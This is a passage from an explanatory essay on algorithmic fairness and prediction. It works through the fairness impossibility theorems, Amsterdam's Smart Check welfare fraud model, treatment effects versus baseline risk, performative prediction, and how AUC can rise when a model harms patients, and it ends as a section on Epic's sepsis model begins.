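Chouldechova published this identity in an equivalent form. The term p/(1 − p) depends only on how common the outcome is in the group. Suppose a tool had a false discovery rate of 40 per cent and a true positive rate of 60 per cent for both groups in Broward County. With base rates of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, its false positive rates would be 42 and 26 per cent respectively. Even this tool would produce most of the gap seen in the COMPAS data.

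The same thing happened in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the original version's results by citizenship. The table converts them to rounded figures per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
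|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation | 597 | 470 |
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| True positive rate | 59.2% | 44.4% |

Lighthouse Reports published the share flagged (53.04 and 34.58 per cent), the false discovery rates and the false positive rates. The other figures are calculated from these. For example, 53.04 per cent of non-Dutch applicants were flagged and a third of those were flagged wrongly, which is 17.68 per cent of the whole group. They made up 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with sound applications. Sound applications were therefore 17.68/43.88, or 40.3 per cent, of the group's total, which leaves a base rate of 59.7 per cent.

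The identity reproduces both false positive rates:

- Non-Dutch: (0.597/0.403) × (0.333/0.667) × 0.592 = 0.44
- Dutch: (0.470/0.530) × (0.396/0.604) × 0.444 = 0.26

The model was much more likely to flag a sound application if the applicant was non-Dutch. Yet a flagged Dutch application was more likely to be sound than a flagged non-Dutch one, so each group could complain that the model treated it worse. The identity implies that if the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive rate to the Dutch level while keeping the non-Dutch false discovery rate at a third, the model would have caught only 35 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation, down from 59 per cent.

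### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova's impossibility result follows from the identity. If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate, and some flags are right and some are wrong, the groups can have equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, but not both.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. It concerns three conditions:

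- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

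This follows from a little algebra. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome, x the average score of people with the outcome, and y the average score of people without it. Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both only when x = 1 and y = 0. The model must then give a score of 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else, which is perfect prediction.

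Neither exception is much use to a court or a welfare office. Nobody can predict rearrest perfectly, and where base rates are equal, the easiest way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help anyone decide. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem covers every method of assigning scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

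The theorems rule out perfect equality on all the measures, but several gaps can shrink at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose better information had allowed Smart Check to reach a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false discovery rate of 10 per cent in both groups, with the same base rates. The gaps in those two rates would have disappeared, the gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 points to 5 (13 per cent against 8), and the gap in the share flagged would have fallen from 18 points to 11.

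A developer faces a forced trade-off only after exhausting the ways to improve the model. Many developers have not done so, since equally accurate models can differ in how they treat groups.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over an algorithm that the Dutch government had used to look for fraud in child care benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. City officials wanted to show that they could do better, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

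In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that using a model for the first screening would let it investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and avoid bias. It expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year. The city explained in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that staff would still check every flag and make the final decision.

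The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The target was weaker than the rest of the design because whether an application had been "investigation-worthy" was partly a matter of opinion, as the city admitted, and the records covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate.

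To judge fairness, the city compared the *false positive share*, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm applicants and that all groups should bear this harm equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that rate as a measure of efficiency. Equal false positive shares would not have protected people with sound applications equally. The original shares were 17.68 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 per cent for Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant with a sound application, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications.

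In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

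The team then *reweighted* the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and a suspect application, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially, and that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had too.

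For about three months in 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports traces the extra investigations to the threshold. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, although chance may have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the men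 and 11 per cent of the women, the women's rate would have been 22 per cent higher, but the difference would have been only 16 people. A gap this large would arise by chance in nearly one pilot in five. If the model made many more false flags than this, chance is a less likely explanation.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, with the biases that the city had found in 2022.

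The impossibility theorems do not explain this failure, because the city had settled on one measure of fairness, which a model can satisfy under the theorems. Smart Check did not meet that measure in live use. It also failed to reduce the number of investigations, which was its main purpose.

### Fairness metrics as narrow targets

A fairness metric gives developers one more number to optimise, and critics object to it for some of the same reasons that they object to accuracy. Developers can close a gap between two groups by making results worse for the better-off group, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Smart Check's original false positive rates would have been equal if the model had wrongly flagged about 95 more people in every 1,000 Dutch applicants, but this would not have helped any non-Dutch applicant. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) argue that many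 methods of enforcing equality between groups level down by default. In medicine this could kill people, because if a screening test finds 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 70 per cent in another, the rates would be equal if the test missed 20 more cancers in every 100 in the first group. A hospital can guard against this by setting a minimum standard for every group and collecting better data on the group with the worst results.

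An error rate can also improve without any change in how the model treats people, as Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have objected. In the Broward County data, COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Suppose the police had arrested another 1,795 Black people who posed little danger, and that all of them received low scores and were never arrested again. These needless arrests would have halved the false positive rate for Black defendants, from 45 to 22 per cent.

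A fairness rule that requires equal treatment may leave people worse off later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues modelled how borrowers' credit scores change after a lender adopts a fairness rule. In one of their examples, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will require a chance of at least 80 per cent. Lending to people in a disadvantaged group whose chance falls between those two thresholds would therefore raise their scores on average. But if a rule requiring equal approval rates pushed the lender to accept people with an even chance of repaying, those borrowers would lose 37.5 points on average.

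"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that requiring equal approval rates, or equal true positive rates, can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how the scores are distributed. The model covers a single round of lending and leaves out other benefits of a loan, such as a home or a business. Fairness rules did better in the model when the lender underestimated a group's ability to repay, which is a common reason for wanting such rules.

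Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall while discriminating against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The British face searches showed this pattern. Yet a city cannot test every combination of characteristics. Five characteristics with two categories each make 32 subgroups, so the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have averaged 50 per subgroup, too few to measure a modest difference in error rates.

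Many of the causes of discrimination lie outside the model. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues that preventing discrimination means dealing with its deeper causes. A metric can measure how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects, but it doesn't show whether there is a good reason for the difference or what happens to the rejected women.

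Faults in the target also affect fairness metrics. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, a model with equal error rates for rearrest can still have unequal error rates for offending.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had objections to Smart Check that a fairer model would not have resolved. In March 2022 it called the experiment disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and asked the city to stop. Members were more worried about living costs, the constant demand for documents and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Smart Check's error rates could not include those people, because it scored only applications.

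These objections are strong against making a fairness metric the goal but much weaker against measuring disparities, because institutions seldom find disparities without looking for them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF said that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did measure disparities, and learned that its model was biased, that its correction had failed and that its caseworkers had biases too.

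Measurement can also lead to better software. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in 2018, Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent. After the National Physical Laboratory's test, the British government bought a new face recognition algorithm and said it had no statistically significant bias.

But somebody has to disclose the results and act on them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, learned of the bias in police face searches only the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the government and the police. Police forces had known for longer. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces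 complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one.

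## Accurate predictions that do not help, or do harm

The third premise of the argument against relying on accuracy is that even a model with none of the faults described so far doesn't determine who should get help. Suppose a college's dropout model predicts the outcome the college cares about and is equally accurate for every group of students. The college can offer extra advice to 100 students. The model estimates how likely each student is to leave, but the college still has to decide which students to advise.

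### Who is at risk and whom an action helps

The model might flag 200 students as at risk, of whom half plan to move to another city and half are failing a course.

| | Drop out without advice | Drop out with advice | Dropouts prevented by advising all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students planning to move | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| 100 students failing a course | 40% | 20% | 20 |

If the college advises the students at highest risk of dropping out, it gives every advising place to those who plan to move and prevents two dropouts, whereas advising the students who are failing prevents 20. The risk estimates are correct, so a more accurate model would not have led to a better choice.

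Statisticians describe this distinction with *potential outcomes*. Let Y be 1 if a student drops out and 0 if not. Each student has an outcome without advice, Y(0), and an outcome with it, Y(1). The *baseline risk*, E[Y(0) | X], is the average outcome without advice among students with features X, here 60 or 40 per cent. The *treatment effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is the average change that advice makes among those students, here −2 or −20 percentage points (negative because advice lowers the dropout rate). Liu and colleagues explain that an institution with limited places gets the best average outcome by choosing the people the action helps most, and that baseline risk is only one of the two averages needed to calculate how much it helps.

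Developers more often estimate E[Y | X], the average outcome in all past records, regardless of what help people received. If the college had advised a random half of its failing students last year, its records would show that 30 per cent of all failing students dropped out. That figure is too high for students who get advice and too low for those who don't, and it becomes misleading as soon as the college expands or ends the programme. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's warning about "zombie predictions" in the courts, where models trained on records from before a reform keep overestimating the risk that defendants pose after it.

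Treatment effects are harder to estimate than risks because nobody can observe the same student both with and without advice, so researchers have to compare different students. The comparison is sound only if the records include both advised and unadvised students of each kind, advising one student doesn't affect another, and the records cover everything that influenced both who got advice and who dropped out. The last condition often fails outside randomised trials. For example, if advisers prefer students who seem motivated and the records don't capture motivation, the advice will look more effective than it is.

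An institution may still have good reasons to prioritise people by baseline risk. Many American cities have used a vulnerability questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, to allocate scarce housing on the principle that the most vulnerable should come first. A city can hold to that principle even when someone less vulnerable would benefit more from the housing. Liu and colleagues accept such reasons but want institutions to state them openly, because the benefit lost by following them depends on how far risk and benefit diverge. Sometimes they diverge very little. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) reports that, in Swiss records, job training tended to help workers at high risk of long-term unemployment most. Caseworkers had nevertheless been less likely to assign those workers to the most effective programmes.

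In American courts, a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date reveals little about which action to take. Judges use these predictions to choose between release and detention, and also to choose candidates for *supervised release*. Supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, whereas a pilot programme in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services instead. These measures will probably affect the same defendant differently, and closer surveillance can make the recorded outcome worse because it catches more technical breaches of the release conditions. A risk score also gives a court no reason to consider a cheaper remedy, such as reminding defendants of their court dates, which reduced the number who failed to appear in research cited by Wang and colleagues.

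Estimating treatment effects does not guarantee a benefit either. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly selected caseworkers received a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each client, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

### When a prediction is enough

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that economists have neglected a large class of decisions that require a forecast but not knowledge of causes. One example is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, which requires only a forecast of rain. The paper contrasts this with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether rain dances work.

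Let a be the action, Y the outcome and π the decision-maker's payoff. A small change in the action alters the payoff by

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct value of the action, which may depend on the outcome. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The product after it is the value of changing the outcome. Umbrellas don't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance has no direct value, so ∂π/∂a is zero and its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

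The paper's main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation is worthwhile only for patients who live long enough to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues took the records of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, trained a model on two-thirds of them to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on the rest. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, and the comparison with the umbrella works best when the decision does not affect the outcome being predicted.

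In that period, 4.2 per cent of all the patients died, compared with 24 per cent of the riskiest tenth. The team simulated giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at median risk instead. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

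Wang and colleagues object that such problems are rare, and that even this one doesn't qualify. The model predicts who will die, but not how much each survivor gains from the operation, how long each takes to recover, or whether a patient in severe pain would accept the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by checking whether the riskiest patients had visited doctors more often for joint pain, or had more physiotherapy or injections. They found no significant difference. But those records measure how much trouble a joint was causing, which is only a rough guide to how much surgery would help.

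Both sides are partly right about the surgery. A patient with a few months to live can gain little from a new knee, so a reliable forecast of death is a good reason to hesitate before operating. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if the model is used only for the riskiest 1 per cent, of whom about 44 per cent died according to the paper's table (56 in its text). But the forecast does not help in choosing between two patients who will both live another ten years.

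Among the other examples in *Prediction Policy Problems*, choosing which restaurants to inspect is close to the umbrella case, because inspectors find violations that already exist. Identifying the young people at highest risk of violence, so that a programme can support them, is closer to the rain dance case, because the programme helps only if it changes what they do. Neither paper counts how many decisions are of each kind. Wang and colleagues report only that they came across no case in which the best intervention could be found without causal knowledge.

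### Risks that past treatment had already lowered

The best-known example comes from a study of pneumonia in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Researchers built several models to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network, a flexible model whose workings are hard to inspect, was more accurate than a model made of simple rules. But anyone could read the rules, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

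Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, or even into intensive care, and had probably sought help sooner because they pay more attention to their breathing.

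Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20 per cent would die at home, and that 10 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly gives asthma patients a risk of 5 per cent and will pass any test on those records. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would send the asthma patients home first, and their death rate would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

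The doctors needed to know the risk without hospital care, E[Y(0) | X]. For asthma patients, the records showed almost only the risk with hospital care, E[Y(1) | X]. More records from the same hospital would not have solved this, because so few of these patients had stayed at home.

The researchers chose a simpler model, logistic regression, to use on patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that nobody had shown the neural network contained the asthma pattern. The team presumed it did because the rule-based model had found the pattern in the data, and they also worried about other bad patterns that nobody had noticed. The case is therefore a near miss, and intensive care is the doctors' likely explanation for the pattern rather than a measured effect. Wang and colleagues expect similar traps in most real applications, because people have usually already acted on any problem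 serious enough to justify a model.

### Warnings, help and the number of places

Schools and universities in the United States have used predictive tools to try to reduce dropout, and Liu and colleagues summarise two evaluations. An observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues (2023), suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. But at Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that MAAPS, an advising programme that used student data, raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

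Georgia State's trial measured the combined effect of the data and the advising, so the result does not establish how much the predictions contributed or whether the university had the better model. A warning alone provides no tutor or counsellor, and a school that receives one still has to find an effective way to help the student. The Georgia State result is fairly secure for that university because the trial used random assignment, while the Wisconsin study could not rule out a small benefit.

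Perdomo and colleagues also argued that Wisconsin could direct help about as well without scoring each student, by using only information about students' surroundings, such as their schools and districts. Suppose two schools have 500 students each, and 120 students at one and 20 at the other will drop out. If the state can help 500 students, it can help everyone at the first school and reach 120 of the 140 future dropouts. A perfect model would reach only 20 more. But if the state can help just 140 students, a perfect model would reach all 140 future dropouts, while picking 140 students at random from the first school would reach about 34. Individual scores are therefore most valuable when the state can help few students and risk varies widely within each school.

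Institutions also choose how many places to offer. Liu and colleagues note that institutions often use predictive models to ration help when providing more of it might serve their goals better. Perdomo has since derived mathematical conditions under which widening access to a programme does more good than improving its predictions.

A college can roughly compare the benefits of a better model, more places and better advice. Suppose that advice prevents one in five of the dropouts it reaches, and that the college has 100 places. If 30 of the 100 students its model ranks highest would drop out without advice, the programme prevents six dropouts. With a better model that identified 40, it would prevent eight. The college could instead add places. If one in five of the next students on the list would drop out, each new place prevents 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04 dropouts, so 50 new places do as much good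 as the better model. At $500 a place, the better model is worth buying only if it costs less than $25,000. Improving the advice could prevent more dropouts than either option. If advice prevented two in five dropouts, the college would prevent 12 with its old model and original 100 places.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts the fastest route may send so many drivers along it that the route becomes slow. Police who patrol an area because a model predicts crime there may make more arrests, which add to the area's crime records. These are examples of *performativity*, the power of a prediction to change the outcome it predicts.

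Performative predictions affect the outcomes they predict, and can make themselves come true or prove false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a medical example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange a follow-up that prevents it. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The readmission prediction will then be scored as wrong because it helped the patient, while the mortality prediction will be scored as right even if the patient could have lived.

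*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mathematical theory of performative prediction, which began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others. In this theory, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data people generate once the model is in use. Risk(θ, D(θ′)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that result from using model θ′. The theory has two definitions of a good model.

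- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from using it: θ_PS = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)). Retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that result from its own use: θ_PO = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Suppose a bank gives a group of similar borrowers a single risk score, s, and charges more interest the higher the score, so that their default rate is 0.1 + 0.5s. If the bank starts with a score of 0.10, then 15 per cent of the borrowers default. It retrains the model and raises the score to 0.15, and 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining the score rises towards 0.20, which is called performatively stable because 20 per cent of borrowers then default and retraining no longer changes the score.

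The stable score does not minimise the average squared loss, p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which for these borrowers simplifies to 0.1 + 0.3s. The loss is 0.16 at the stable score and 0.10 at a score of zero. The performatively optimal model therefore predicts that nobody will default, although 10 per cent do. It has the lowest loss because fewer borrowers default when interest is low.

In this case, the optimal score also happens to suit the borrowers. But suppose a more fragile group has a default rate of 0.5 + 0.5s. The average loss becomes 0.5 − 0.5s, which is lowest when the score is 1. The bank predicts that all the borrowers will default and sets its interest rate accordingly, and they all default. The model is stable, optimal and right about every borrower, yet half of them would have repaid at the lowest interest rate.

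Both definitions concern only the accuracy of predictions, so a model can meet either one and still harm the people whose lives its predictions change. Repeated retraining can often find a stable model if people's behaviour changes smoothly with the model, but finding an optimal one usually requires learning how people would respond to every model the bank might use. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the bank could avoid part of the problem by predicting default at each interest rate, though borrowers might still change their behaviour to suit the model.

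### When harm makes a model look better

Hospitals commonly check a deployed model by measuring its AUC again. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that the AUC can rise because the model is harming patients.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients it expects to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

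Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Those with slow tumours have a 60 per cent chance of survival with or without radiotherapy. Those with fast tumours have a 40 per cent chance with radiotherapy and a 20 per cent chance without it.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
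| Everyone (before the model) | 60 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours (the model's policy) | 60 | 20 | 40% | 0.71 |
| Only patients with fast tumours | 60 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |

Because the model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors whom it ranked high and the share of patients who died whom it ranked low, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in an earlier version of the paper. Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones, so it was (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71.

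Twenty more patients died, which made the model better at telling the two groups apart. Treating only the fast tumours would have spared half the patients the side effects without causing more deaths, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. A hospital that judged the policies by AUC would choose the one that led to the extra deaths.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- the model uses one feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth;
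- before deployment, doctors treated everyone or nobody;
- after deployment, doctors treat the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold and not the other group;
- the proportions of the two groups stay the same.

Only one group's treatment can then change. The AUC rises if the change widens the gap between the groups' outcomes and falls if it narrows the gap. If treatment improves survival in at least one group and worsens it in neither, a policy of treating the patients with the better outlook cannot lower the AUC. This holds whether the model predicted past outcomes well or badly. Whether the policy does harm depends on which patients the hospital treated before. The table below is condensed from van Amsterdam and colleagues.

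| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

Successful prevention can make a useful model look inaccurate. Suppose a model sorts patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group of 100 each, and that without treatment 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. The hospital starts giving the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but it also lowers the model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.56, where 0.5 is random guessing. If a manager withdrew the model because of its poor AUC, the hospital could no longer use it to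 decide whom to treat, and the heart attacks would return.

Calibration behaves differently. Let π₀(x) be 1 if doctors used to treat patients with feature x and 0 if they didn't, and let π₁(x) describe the policy under the model in the same way. The probability of the outcome among these patients changes by

[π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x],

which is the change in treatment multiplied by the treatment effect. A model that was calibrated before deployment, and that gives the two groups different scores, can remain calibrated only if this product is zero for both. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment made no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

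A calibration check would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent survived. But it would also have flagged the heart drug, because the model predicted a 30 per cent risk of heart attack and only 15 per cent of patients had one. Poor calibration after deployment can show that something changed, but not whether the change was good.

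The word "useless" is a little too strong. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital stopped radiotherapy only for slow tumours, survival would stay the same and the model would remain calibrated, but those patients would avoid the side effects. With more features, patients who share a score may also differ. If a new policy helped some of them and harmed as many others, the score could stay calibrated even though many patients' outcomes had changed.

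No one knows how often models do this kind of harm. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or nobody. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated moderate treatment effects and found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, so the result doesn't depend on extreme numbers. Doctors already use scores in the way the example describes. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for guidance on monitoring medical AI that concentrates on predictive performance, which cannot show whether patients are better off.

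### Where to steer people

When predictions change outcomes, developers could try to allow for this by choosing predictions that will come true once people have reacted to them. Zezulka and Genin show what this could mean for the pneumonia patients. Asthma patients predicted to be at low risk would be sent home, where many would die, while those predicted to be at high risk would go to intensive care, where most would live. Either prediction would turn out wrong. A prediction of intermediate risk might turn out accurate, because it might lead to an intermediate level of care and an intermediate death rate, but more patients would die than if the prediction had been high.

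The alternative is to choose predictions for their consequences. Perdomo suggests that the aim of prediction may be partly to steer outcomes towards socially desirable targets. Someone then has to decide what is desirable, and a bank, its borrowers and a regulator may disagree. Zezulka and Genin object that steering requires this question to be settled before the modelling starts. Either the developers impose their own values without a democratic mandate, or they adopt somebody else's and produce figures that are useless to anyone who disagrees with those values.

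Adjusting predictions to steer decisions may also stop working once people notice it. Zezulka and Genin imagine caseworkers in Graz, Austria, who reserve the best training courses for jobseekers at moderate risk. Developers who want to narrow the gap between men and women label more women as moderate risk, and at first the gap narrows. Then the caseworkers notice that the risk scores have shifted, suspect the scores are too low, and start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men.

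Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar dilemma raised by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. Welcoming performativity may let values shape a model so much that nobody trusts it, while trying to cancel it out may sacrifice benefits. They also point to *performative power*, a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour. A firm with a lot of this power can use predictions to steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

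Zezulka and Genin propose predicting what would happen under each available action and publishing all the estimates. "High risk of long-term unemployment" can mean that a worker will stay unemployed without help, or even with it. A caseworker might offer training on the first reading but save the training place for somebody else on the second. Separate estimates with and without training would remove the ambiguity, and people with different values could use the same figures.

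Some policymakers want to reserve training for workers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment because they think it would be wasted on those at high risk, while others want to put the neediest first. In the Swiss data, giving priority to high-risk workers narrowed the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall, so it could have satisfied both sides. A forecast of who would remain unemployed could not have shown this, because it does not estimate the effect of training.

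The proposal requires good estimates of treatment effects, which are possible only under certain conditions. The Pittsburgh researchers could not have supplied both figures for patients with asthma, because they had almost no records of what happened to those who stayed at home.

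## Context the data leave out

Many hospitals and courts lack the data or staff to build a predictive model, so they buy one or adopt a free one. The model comes with an accuracy figure that its developer measured elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues warn that such figures are often a poor guide to how a system will perform in the institution that adopts it.

Critics often put the point more loosely, by saying that models are blind to context. That complaint covers three separate failures:

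- the setting differs from the training data, so the same features lead to different outcomes or the people are of a different kind;
- the working conditions differ from the test, so the model receives poorer inputs or staff cannot use its output as the developer assumed;
- nobody recorded the facts that decided a person's outcome, so the model is inaccurate even in the place where it was built.

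### A sepsis alarm in other people's hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the record software used in many American hospitals, built a model to warn of sepsis. It developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model scored every patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals began using the model.

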